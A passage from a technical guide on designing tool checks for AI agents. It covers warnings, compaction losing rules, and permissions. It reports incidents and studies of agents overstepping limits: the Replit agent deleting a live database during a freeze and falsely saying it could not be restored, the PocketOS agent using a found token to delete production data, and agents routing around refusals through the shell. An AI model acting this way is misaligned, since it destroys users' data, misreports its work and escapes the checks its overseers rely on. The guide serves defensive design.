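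1. The text of the warning enters the model's context.
2. It arrives before the tool sends the emails.
3. It is still in the context when the model decides to send them.
4. The model acts on it, by changing the group or asking the user.

If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time when the ones before it do, the warning works in only 66% of cases. The earlier comparison of rejecting and warning assumed that an agent would correct 60% of errors after a warning. That share, *h*, depends on all four conditions, so it is zero if any of them never holds.

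### Reaching the model before the effect

Programmers often write warnings for someone other than the model. If the tool's code records the 600 closed accounts only in the server's log, a developer may read about them later, but the model won't receive the warning. A harness may also cut off the end of a long result to save space, which would remove a warning placed after a list of 4,000 recipients.

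Client software can also lose a warning, for example when a tool drops the HTTP header that carries OKD's warnings. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a similar problem with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. A server can display a notice before login, but an agent that runs a single command non-interactively may never receive it.

Anyone testing a warning should record whether it reached the model, because a warning that never arrived looks the same in the results as one the model ignored. Lia and Dipta (2026) took this precaution in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, where they planted misleading messages in the data that agents worked with.

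A warning can also arrive too late. Suppose the tool sends the emails and returns this:

```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "sent": 4000,
  "warnings": ["600 recipients have closed their accounts"]
}
```

By then the 600 people have their invitations, and a harness that checks only `status` will record an ordinary success. The tool should return the warning in a preview, while `sent` is still 0.

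An agent reads a warning in the tool's description before calling the tool, but the warning has to be general because the agent hasn't picked a group yet. The agent may also read it hours before it becomes relevant.

### Warnings that a summary drops

When a long task exceeds the model's context window, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary can describe the work done and remaining but omit what the agent must not do. Researchers have tested this with rules from users and operators, but a tool's warning could be lost in the same way.

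In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks such as preparing to roll back a software release, where the agent needed approval to carry out the rollback. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, 100 times under each condition. The agents never overstepped their limits when they had the full history or a summary that included the limits, but they did so in 87% of runs when the summary left the limits out. Because the researchers chose what to omit, the result doesn't show how often ordinary summaries leave out such limits.

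In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a gpt-oss-120b agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing before its context was compacted, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100.

Whether an agent breaks a rule can depend more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acts on it. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents working from a summary by a GLM model broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs, whichever model was acting. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, the range was 33% to 93%. Each combination of models had only 15 runs.

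Evidence from real coding sessions is less alarming. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints and found that summaries dropped 48 of them, half of which never became relevant again.

| Share of cases in which the agent broke the rule | Summary kept the rule | Summary dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 0% | 87% |
| *Governance Decay* | 0% | 38% |
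| *Lost in Context Compaction* | 8% (2 of 25) | 37% (28 of 75) |
| *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* | 19% (26 of 137) | 29% (7 of 24) |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the last row. But in that row, agents broke nearly a fifth of the relevant rules that the summary had kept, so keeping a rule in the summary doesn't ensure that agents follow it.

A tool's designer usually can't control the summary, but the tool can repeat its warning in every result where it matters. The warning's wording may also help. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested software that identified rules by their wording and restored them after compression. The software recovered about half of the loss, because it missed rules phrased as statements. Such software would be more likely to recognize "Do not write to the staging database" than "The staging database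 is shared with production", so a warning could include both.

### What models do with a warning they have read

Munirathinam's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a warning. Five models logged in to a server to check its free disk space, 20 times with each version of a notice. The versions differed only in their directive. Agents were asked to withdraw in the "deny" version, while in the "warn" version they could continue but were asked to acknowledge the notice.

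| Model | Withdrew after "deny" | Acknowledged "warn" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

(The fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed the notice in most runs.) The models evidently distinguished the directives, since none withdrew after "warn". They treated the warning as permission to continue and never told the operator about it.

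Checking disk space was harmless, so this experiment measured whether agents pass a warning on, not whether a warning prevents an error. It also used models that are now old. There seems to be no published comparison of error rates for the same tool with and without a warning in its description, its results or the system prompt, so *h* is still a guess for current models.

Munirathinam also told agents to halt partway through a task, to test where such a message should appear. When the message came at the end of a command's output, two OpenAI models never mentioned it in 20 runs. When it came as a separate message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 but still finished the task every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the message was in the output.

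On another task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs when the decision was left to them. All 120 runs stopped when the same message triggered a control device: the harness detected the message and ended the loop itself.

Models can overlook helpful text as well. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed task solutions where agents would come across them. In more than 96% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 saw a solution to a coding task but didn't use it, they didn't mention it in their reasoning.

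Newer models differ widely in whether they point out contradictions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) had a user insist on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash each went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 never did so in six replies each. A designer who relies on warnings therefore has to test them again whenever the model changes.

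Making models obey everything in a tool result wouldn't be a solution. Lia and Dipta planted messages in which someone other than the user asked for a change to the task, such as a different password. On average, 16 models failed 42.2% of the tasks because of these messages. A model that correctly ignores such messages may also ignore a warning that gives orders. It therefore seems safer for a warning to give a fact the model can check, such as the number of closed accounts, than an order such as "STOP IMMEDIATELY".

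Warnings look more effective when they accompany a refusal. *AgentLTL* (2026) blocked calls that broke a rule and told the model why. Models repeated the same call on the next turn at most about 4% of the time. But this result is largely due to the block, because the model couldn't finish that step by ignoring the message.

### Noticing errors without a warning

Researchers began studying a related problem in 2024. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator, which returned wrong answers without any error message. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. The researchers then added a disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and asked the models to verify its output. These are the shares of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step:

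| Model | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

A general warning worked here because the models could do the arithmetic themselves. The same disclaimer on a customer database would give a model nothing to check the records against. Warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct answers when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output.

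These models are obsolete, but silent errors remain a problem. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents received error messages for malformed code but none for wrong business decisions, such as storing damaged LED boards in a fridge. The agents almost always reported success.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force, meant to prevent any changes to production systems. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

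The freeze consisted only of instructions, and SaaStr writes that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for development and live data, so the agent could reach live records with the same access it used for testing.

The warnings reached the agent before the deletion, but it is unclear whether they were all still in its context after more than 100 hours of work. The agent's own explanations don't settle this, because it also said that the database couldn't be restored, which was false, and SaaStr recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including its effect on databases. So Lemkin, too, had apparently missed relevant text.

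Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. With separate databases, an agent that doesn't follow an instruction still can't delete live records from the development side. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. To enforce one, Replit would have to block the agent's changes until a person lifted the freeze.

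An instruction makes each wrong call less likely, but the risk accumulates over many calls. If an agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time when it applies, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 such cases is 63%. An agent can also break rules that it can recite. When its user asked for an explanation, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 listed the safety rules it had violated.

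Instructions can still be enough in most cases. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B a policy in its system prompt, then added a device that refused calls that broke the rules. Over 200 runs, the success rate rose only from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could be chance. The device refused 12 calls in 10 of the runs. Stopping those 12 calls might not justify a device if each risked a refund of a few dollars, but it would if each could delete a company's database.

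### Drug alerts and habituation

Hospitals have long used warnings that people can dismiss. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or an unusual dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 6,551 overrides of 7,098 interaction alerts (92%) at a Saudi hospital in 2020.

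An override isn't always a failure. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% in Poly's review. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may also override an alert and then act on it, for example by ordering a heart test.

Clinicians may develop alert fatigue because they have too much information to process, or because seeing the same alert repeatedly desensitizes them (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described this desensitization: "you just click through them automatically".

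False alarms in earlier sessions can't desensitize a model that starts each session afresh, unless the agent keeps notes between sessions and has written that the warning is harmless. Because the model doesn't carry over what happened in earlier sessions, it also won't learn from a warning that proved right.

Something like habituation seems possible within a session. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on queues of ten items, such as files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, for example because of a legal hold. The third item either resembled the seventh but was fine to delete, or was an ordinary file. Handling the look-alike correctly led models to break the rule at item seven. A series of harmless warnings might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

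Too many warnings may be a problem for models as well as people, since a model is probably more likely to miss one important warning among 30 trivial ones. If models have been trained on records of programmers ignoring routine warnings, they could also have learned to ignore them. Developers can check the tool's log for warnings that never lead to a change, and remove those warnings from the tool.

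### Six responses to an error

Clayton Lewis and Donald Norman compiled a list of six ways a system can respond to a mistake. Chase and Stewart count the first as a warning and the other five as controls.

| Response | What the system does | Where it suits an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Signals the mistake and continues | Judgment calls |
| Gagging | Stops until someone clears the mistake | Irreversible actions |
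| Nonresponse | Doesn't accept the input and gives no signal | Nowhere |
| Self-correct | Signals the mistake and suggests a similar correct action | Searches and other harmless calls |
| Talk about it | Opens a dialog to agree on what the user intended | Ambiguous requests |
| Teach me | Learns what the mistaken action was meant to do, and does that next time | Rarely |

Chase and Stewart think gagging and nonresponse can be efficient for experienced employees, who know what went wrong, but frustrating for new ones. An agent without saved notes is new to the tool in every session, so a tool that stops it should explain why. Nonresponse is worse for an agent than for a person, because it looks like a lost reply and the agent may try again.

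The argument for self-correction is that undoing a bad suggestion takes no effort. This holds when a search tool suggests "San Jose" for "San Jse", but not when a deletion tool replaces a customer number that doesn't exist with the nearest one that does. Asking about an error works best when the question goes to the user, who knows which San Jose they meant, because the model may only guess again.

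A tool that learns from mistakes could change its behavior between sessions without notifying the model. If the tool learned that "inactive customers" usually meant people with closed accounts, the next agent to use the phrase in its ordinary sense would get the wrong customers. It's safer for a developer to study the mistakes and change the schema or the description.

Chase and Stewart considered the last three responses too complex for mistake-proofing, which should be simple and cheap. That objection is weaker for software, where a suggestion or a question to the user may take only a few lines of code.

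### When a warning is the better choice

Warnings are most useful for judgment calls, but a designer should first check whether a measurable limit would work. Chase and Stewart give the example of printers, who used to judge the evenness of color by eye and now use a light meter with a set limit. A tool can't measure whether a discount is unwise, but it can refuse any discount above 30% and warn about those between 15% and 30%.

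Warnings also suit rules that have legitimate exceptions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care, of which clinicians accepted 40%. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of the overrides to be appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, blocking these prescriptions would have prevented about 4,700 inappropriate overrides and 10,200 appropriate ones. The true proportions may differ because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most alerts, but a block would still have needed a quick way to make exceptions.

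The cost of stopping correct calls also matters, though less when the agent ignores warnings. In the earlier example, rejection was better than a warning if an error did more than about $500 of damage. If the agent ignored every warning, that threshold would fall to about $200.

Developers can also use warnings to test a stricter rule before enforcing it, as with a new Kubernetes policy. If the group was wrong in 95 of 100 logged warnings about closed accounts, the developer could make `email_customers` reject such groups and let a person release the few messages that former customers should receive.

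## Closing the paths around a mistake-proofed tool

A manufacturing engineer wrote to a Lean Enterprise Institute advice column that supervisors at the plant kept disconnecting the poka-yoke devices in the machines. The supervisors said that operators couldn't run production and also cope with such complicated equipment. Ballé (2011), in *Why Create Poka-yokes—and Why Disconnect Them?*, replied that this wasn't unusual. Supervisors tend to disconnect a device when it adds to the operators' work, is so strict that the machine keeps stopping, or gives too many false alarms.

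One of Ballé's examples is a car parts supplier that put a light on each bin to show which part came next. A sensor stopped the process if the operator skipped a bin or reached into the same one twice. But operators had to reach over a conveyor into large containers, so they often dropped a part and had to reach in again. This stopped the process several times an hour, and each time the operator had to call the supervisor and document the stop.

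Baudin, answering the same letter, argues that no sensible supervisor would disconnect a device that makes the work easier, so the disconnected ones probably add work. If an operator picks from ten bins, putting lids on the nine wrong ones prevents a wrong pick and saves time looking for the right bin. Scanning a bar code to confirm each pick takes extra time, so Baudin expects the supervisor to "pull the plug" on the scanner during the next production rush.

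People who use agents also turn off checks. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and that some turned on a setting that removed them all.

An agent can also get around a check that is still connected. Suppose a deletion tool has a dry run and a limit on how many records it can delete, but the agent also has a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and a password for the same database. The agent can then delete records through the shell without running the tool's checks.

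### Why an agent takes another path

An agent can end up on an unchecked path without trying to avoid the check. When a tool refuses a call, the model gets an error message and still has the user's task to finish. Many error messages report faults that the agent should work around, such as a missing package or a mistyped file name. A deliberate refusal is often worded similarly, so the model may treat it as another fault to work around. If a shell is available, trying the operation there is a natural next step, because models are good at using shell commands.

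Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" if it understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking. The company treats honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one, as a separate category. The devices described here are all designed for an agent that is trying to do its task correctly.

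*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are trash, and another is an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. In the paper's example, three of four coding agents deleted the credentials.

The full test had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Three of the products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, pauses for confirmation before it continues, and overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products. The products differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that the software around a model can affect how often it oversteps as much as the model does.

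Stating the limits in the prompt also helped. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt described what the user had authorized, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that description. Users rarely write such a description, though, and it is only an instruction, which the agent can fail to follow.

*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behavior in 19.5% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs. Its software designs scenarios to bring out this behavior, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user, but a designer has to plan for the cases where it does neither.

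### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes car rental software. Accounts differ on how it did this. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, but PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both describe a Railway API token.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane recounts an incident involving Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6.

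1. While doing a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of disk storage.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

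Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Such explanations aren't reliable evidence, but this one fits the events. The agent was overeager in using a token it happened to find, and it made an honest mistake in confusing production with staging.

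The agent hadn't tried a checked path and been refused. It went straight to the API, where most of the existing checks didn't apply.

| Check | Where it applied | Effect on the agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against destructive commands | The agent's instructions | A warning at most |
| 48 hours to undo a deletion | Railway's dashboard | None |
| Review of a list of changes before they take effect | Railway's staged changes feature | None |
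| A fixed set of tools, limited to chosen projects | Railway's Model Context Protocol server | None |
| Token authentication | Every API request | Passed, because the token covered the whole account |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* confirms that a project token works in only one environment.

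Both seem partly right. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted a production volume. However, a project token limits where its holder can act, but apparently not which operations they can perform. If Crane had made a project token to manage domains in production, an agent that found it could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept separate off-site backups. The API call had also marked the customer's own backups for deletion, which made them look unavailable. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (quoted in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

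A week after the deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for API deletions. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and said it would review how users choose a token's scope.

The delay also protects people. *Postgress volume lost*, a customer report from eleven days before the PocketOS incident, describes a customer who found two volumes attached to one database, tried to fix the conflict by deleting one through the API, and picked the wrong one. The company therefore had at least one report of the gap before an agent encountered it.

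By August 2026 the delay seems to have applied on every path. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg made the same complaint as meirelon, this time about both the API and the dashboard's agent, which each reported success while the volume stayed in the list.

### Listing effects instead of tools

One of the rules that the PocketOS agent admitted breaking was about destructive git commands. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so even the written rule named the wrong thing. A check built into one tool has the same gap. To avoid it, a designer can start from the effects:

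1. List the effects to prevent or limit, such as "customer records are lost" or "a customer receives an email".
2. List every path to each effect, including paths that depend on credentials stored where the agent could find them.
3. Find the resource that the paths share, and put the check there.
4. Close the paths that nobody needs, for example by revoking old tokens.

For lost customer records, the list might look like this:

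| Path | Does a check inside the deletion tool run? | Where a shared check could go |
|---|---|---|
| The `delete_customers` tool | Yes | The database |
| A database command from the shell | No | The database |
| A script that changes the database's structure | No | The database |
| The hosting company's API | No | The hosting company's service |

The first three paths all go through the database, but the fourth deletes the storage underneath it, so a check at the database alone isn't enough. Railway's delay isn't enough alone either, because it doesn't apply when someone empties the tables and leaves the volume in place.

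In the database, permissions can do most of the work. The administrator gives the agent its own account, which can read and add customers but can't delete them. Deletion happens through a stored function, a small program that the database itself runs:

```sql
REVOKE DELETE, TRUNCATE ON customers FROM agent_account;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION delete_customers TO agent_account;
```

The function runs with its owner's permissions, so it can delete records even though the agent's account can't. It can also contain the count check. The `delete_customers` tool calls this function, and an agent working from the shell must also call it, because the database rejects any other deletion from that account. This works only if the account doesn't own the table, since an owner can remove the whole table. The designer should also review permission to update records, because overwriting a customer's details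 also loses the data.

The next safeguard is to give agents narrow credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says these are rare because agents are useful for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. It recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and restricting the tool's arguments, the amount of data it returns, and the authority a helper agent inherits. The PocketOS token, which nobody had given the agent for its task, shows why stored credentials should be reviewed too.

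Some researchers have built such permissions into software that sits between agents and applications. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, use the example of a user who asks an agent to find room on a calendar for a meeting. If the agent has access to the whole calendar, it might make room by deleting other events. In AC4A, each permission combines a resource with an action. For example, a user could grant permission to read and create events on October 15, 2026:

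`Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` with `read` and `create`

When the agent attempts an action, AC4A works out which permissions the action requires and blocks it unless the user has granted all of them. Deleting an event requires `write`, so the agent can add a meeting but can't remove one. The same permissions apply whether the agent uses the calendar's API or its web page, which closes the second path.

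AC4A depends on each application to report correctly which resources an action affects. Sharma and Grossman also acknowledge that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that it takes the correct action. The agent could still put the meeting at the wrong time on October 15.

A check at the resource usually has less information about the task than one in the harness. A database receives an account's request to delete 12 customer records, but not the user's instructions to the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that methods differ in the operations they observe, the context they have, and the effects they can prevent. It therefore makes sense to keep the preview and the user's confirmation in the tool, and to put the limits that must always hold in the database.

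Sometimes there is no convenient single place to block every path. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through the shell. The sandbox restricts shell commands and any programs they start, but not the built-in Read tool. Permission rules cover the built-in tools. To keep a file private, a user therefore has to configure both. The university says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

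### Filtering the text of commands

Instead of restricting the database, a developer could have the harness refuse shell commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. This is quick to set up and can stop some common slips. But many differently worded commands can have the same effect, so the list will be incomplete. The filter will also block harmless commands, such as a search of the documentation for the word "delete". A database permission avoids both problems because it applies to the operation itself, however the agent worded the command.

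A model can judge commands better than a list of patterns can. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and considers what each action would do. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real overeager actions.

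In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but incorrectly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

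The classifier can stop an action that the agent has permission to take but the user didn't want. The database permission can't do that, but it reliably blocks the kind of deletion it covers, while the classifier misses one in six. If a mistaken deletion would be permanent, the permission should come first.

### General tools or dedicated ones

Taking the shell away would close many paths, but it would remove much of what makes an agent useful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues for building on general tools that Claude already understands. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only a shell and a text editor to score 49% on SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time. Claude Code is built on the same two tools.

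General tools also combine in ways their designers didn't plan. With code, a model can call several tools, filter the results, and read only the part it needs. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. If a developer replaced the shell with 50 narrow tools, the model would probably lose some of this ability, and the developer would have to add another tool whenever a user needed something new.

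A dedicated tool makes an action easier for the harness to check. The harness receives any shell command as a string of text, whatever the command does, but a call to `delete_customers` has named arguments that the harness can validate, show to the user, or log. Anthropic suggests using reversibility to decide which actions need their own tools, and requiring the user's confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

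| Action | Suitable tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project's code | Shell | Useful combinations vary, and nothing changes |
| Edit a source file | Editor that checks for changes since the last read | Version control can restore the old text |
| Delete customer records | Dedicated tool | The loss may be permanent |
| Email customers | Dedicated tool | Nobody can recall the message |

Anthropic advises developers to reconsider this division as models improve, because a check that made up for an old model's weakness can hold back a new one. It also suggests that auto mode may reduce the need for dedicated tools where users trust the general direction of the work. That seems reasonable for edits and builds. For deletions, a better model would make fewer errors, but each error would do just as much damage.

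A dedicated tool doesn't restrict the shell beside it. If both use the same database password, the agent can bypass the tool's check by deleting customers through the shell. The developer can prevent this by giving the shell a database account that can't delete customers, and the agent can still use its general tools for everything else.

### Making the checked path easier

Baudin's lids last because they save the operator work, and a checked tool can also save an agent work. Suppose an agent has to remove 12 duplicate customers. If the tool takes one identifier at a time and requires a written justification for each, the agent has to make 12 justified calls, and a single database command looks much simpler. If the tool instead accepts the import's number, finds the duplicates, and returns a plan for approval, the agent needs only two calls and doesn't have to write a query.

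The agent that deleted 48,218 files had written its own script because the existing one couldn't do the job. Making the checked tool convenient wouldn't guarantee that agents used it, but they would try the other paths less often, so the database would reject fewer attempts.

When a tool refuses a call, the message should make clear that the refusal is deliberate. "This account may not delete customers. Use `plan_deletion`, or ask the user" is clearer than "Permission denied", which could also mean that the agent has the wrong password. In auto mode, a blocked action comes back with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user.

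Railway has also tried to make a safer path more convenient. With its Model Context Protocol server, a user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. The tokens are short-lived, and none are stored on disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools. That applies at most to what the agent does through the server. An agent that also has a shell and finds an old token can still call the API directly, so users who switch to the server should revoke the tokens they no longer need.

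Checks should also be no stricter than people can handle. Ballé describes an electronics company that ordered its plants to stop each machine at the first defect. This caused chaos in its Asian plants wherever the process was unstable, so those plants marked some machines to stop and let others keep running. The campaign still cut complaints by 30% worldwide. A company with an unreliable agent could likewise enforce its strictest limits on permanent deletions first. If it blocks every questionable action from the start, someone will probably give the agent an administrator's password to get the work done.

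Ballé thinks the best devices come from the operators who use them. In one plant, operators who kept switching between two bins covered the one they didn't need. Developers can get similar ideas from agents' logs. If agents often give up on `delete_customers` and use the shell because the tool can't filter by import date, the developer should add that filter.

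## A deletion tool redesigned and tested

A single request to delete data can go wrong in several ways, so a deletion tool usually needs several devices. Consider an invented company (its figures and code are made up too) with 40,000 accounts in its live database. Some are test accounts that its own teams created to try out new features. A separate staging database has its own account numbers. A user asks an agent to remove the quality assurance (QA) team's 12 expired test accounts from the live database. The agent has one tool, `run_sql(query)`, which runs any command in either database. A correct call would be:

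```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE is_test AND owner_team = 'qa' AND expires_on < '2026-12-01';
```

The agent could make at least five errors:

- It leaves out the `WHERE` clause and deletes all 40,000 accounts.
- It looks up the 12 account numbers in staging and deletes those numbers from the live database, where they belong to customers.
- It lists the right accounts, turns to other work for two days, and then deletes from the old list, although the QA team has renewed one of them.
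- The command times out after it has worked. The agent runs it again the next morning with a new date and deletes three more accounts that expired overnight.
- It picks the sales team's test accounts, of which 12 also happen to have expired.

The company chooses a device for each error.

| Error | Device | Sensing method | When it inspects | Response | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing filter | Two required filters, and a count compared with the 12 in the request | Contact and fixed-value | During planning | Rejects | A wrong filter that also matches 12 |
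| Wrong environment | Comparison with the environment in the request | Contact | During planning | Rejects | A user who chose the wrong environment |
| Stale list | Version tags and a 15-minute limit | Motion-step | Just before deletion | Rejects | Changes recorded in other tables |
| Repeated call | One deletion per request | Fixed-value | Just before deletion | Rejects, or returns the first result | A request that the user filed twice |
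| Wrong 12 accounts | Preview with each account's team and last login | Contact, by a reader | Between planning and deletion | Flags | Every error that the reader overlooks |

All five are source inspections, because they run before the deletion. Only the preview depends on a reader.

### The new tool

The user now files the request on a form that asks for the environment and the number of accounts. The harness stores the answers in a task record that the model can't change. The agent keeps `run_sql` for reading, through a database account that can't write. To delete anything, it has to use two new tools:

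```json
[
  {
    "name": "plan_deletion",
    "description": "Lists expired test accounts. Deletes nothing.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "owner_team": { "enum": ["qa", "sales", "support"] },
        "expired_before": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
      },
      "required": ["owner_team", "expired_before"],
      "additionalProperties": false
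    }
  },
  {
    "name": "apply_deletion",
    "description": "Deletes the accounts in a plan. The owning team can restore them for 30 days.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "plan_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["plan_id"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
]
```

The service does the rest. In the code below, `reject` cancels the operation and sends the agent a message that nothing has changed. `task` isn't in the schema because the harness adds it to each call.

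```
plan_deletion(task, owner_team, expired_before):
    if task.environment != this service's environment:
        reject "This request is for the other environment."
    if expired_before > today:
        reject "The date must not be in the future."
    rows = undeleted test accounts that match both filters
    if count(rows) != task.expected:
        reject "The number of matches differs from the request."
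    save a plan with the task, ids, versions and time
    return plan_id and each account's name, team and last login

apply_deletion(task, plan_id):
    begin transaction
    lock the task, the plan and the accounts in the plan
    if plan.task != task:
        reject "This plan belongs to another request."
    if task.applied_plan == plan_id:
        return task.result                        # a retry
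    if task.applied_plan exists:
        reject "This request is already complete."
    if the plan is over 15 minutes old or any version differs:
        reject "The list is out of date. Make a new plan."
    mark the accounts as deleted, with a purge date in 30 days
    task.applied_plan = plan_id
    task.result = the ids and a restore link
    commit
    return task.result
```

Both the schema and the count guard against a missing filter. Multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both fail is valid only if the failures are independent, and one faulty software update could disable both. For two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a range of 0% to 10% for how often both fail at once, depending on how much the failures overlap. Multiplying gives 2%, which could be five times too low.

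### Is it worth rejecting 15 correct calls?

Suppose the company handles 1,000 such requests, with one deletion call each, and later establishes which calls were faulty.

| Error | Faulty calls | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing filter | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong environment | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Stale list | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong 12 accounts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 3 |

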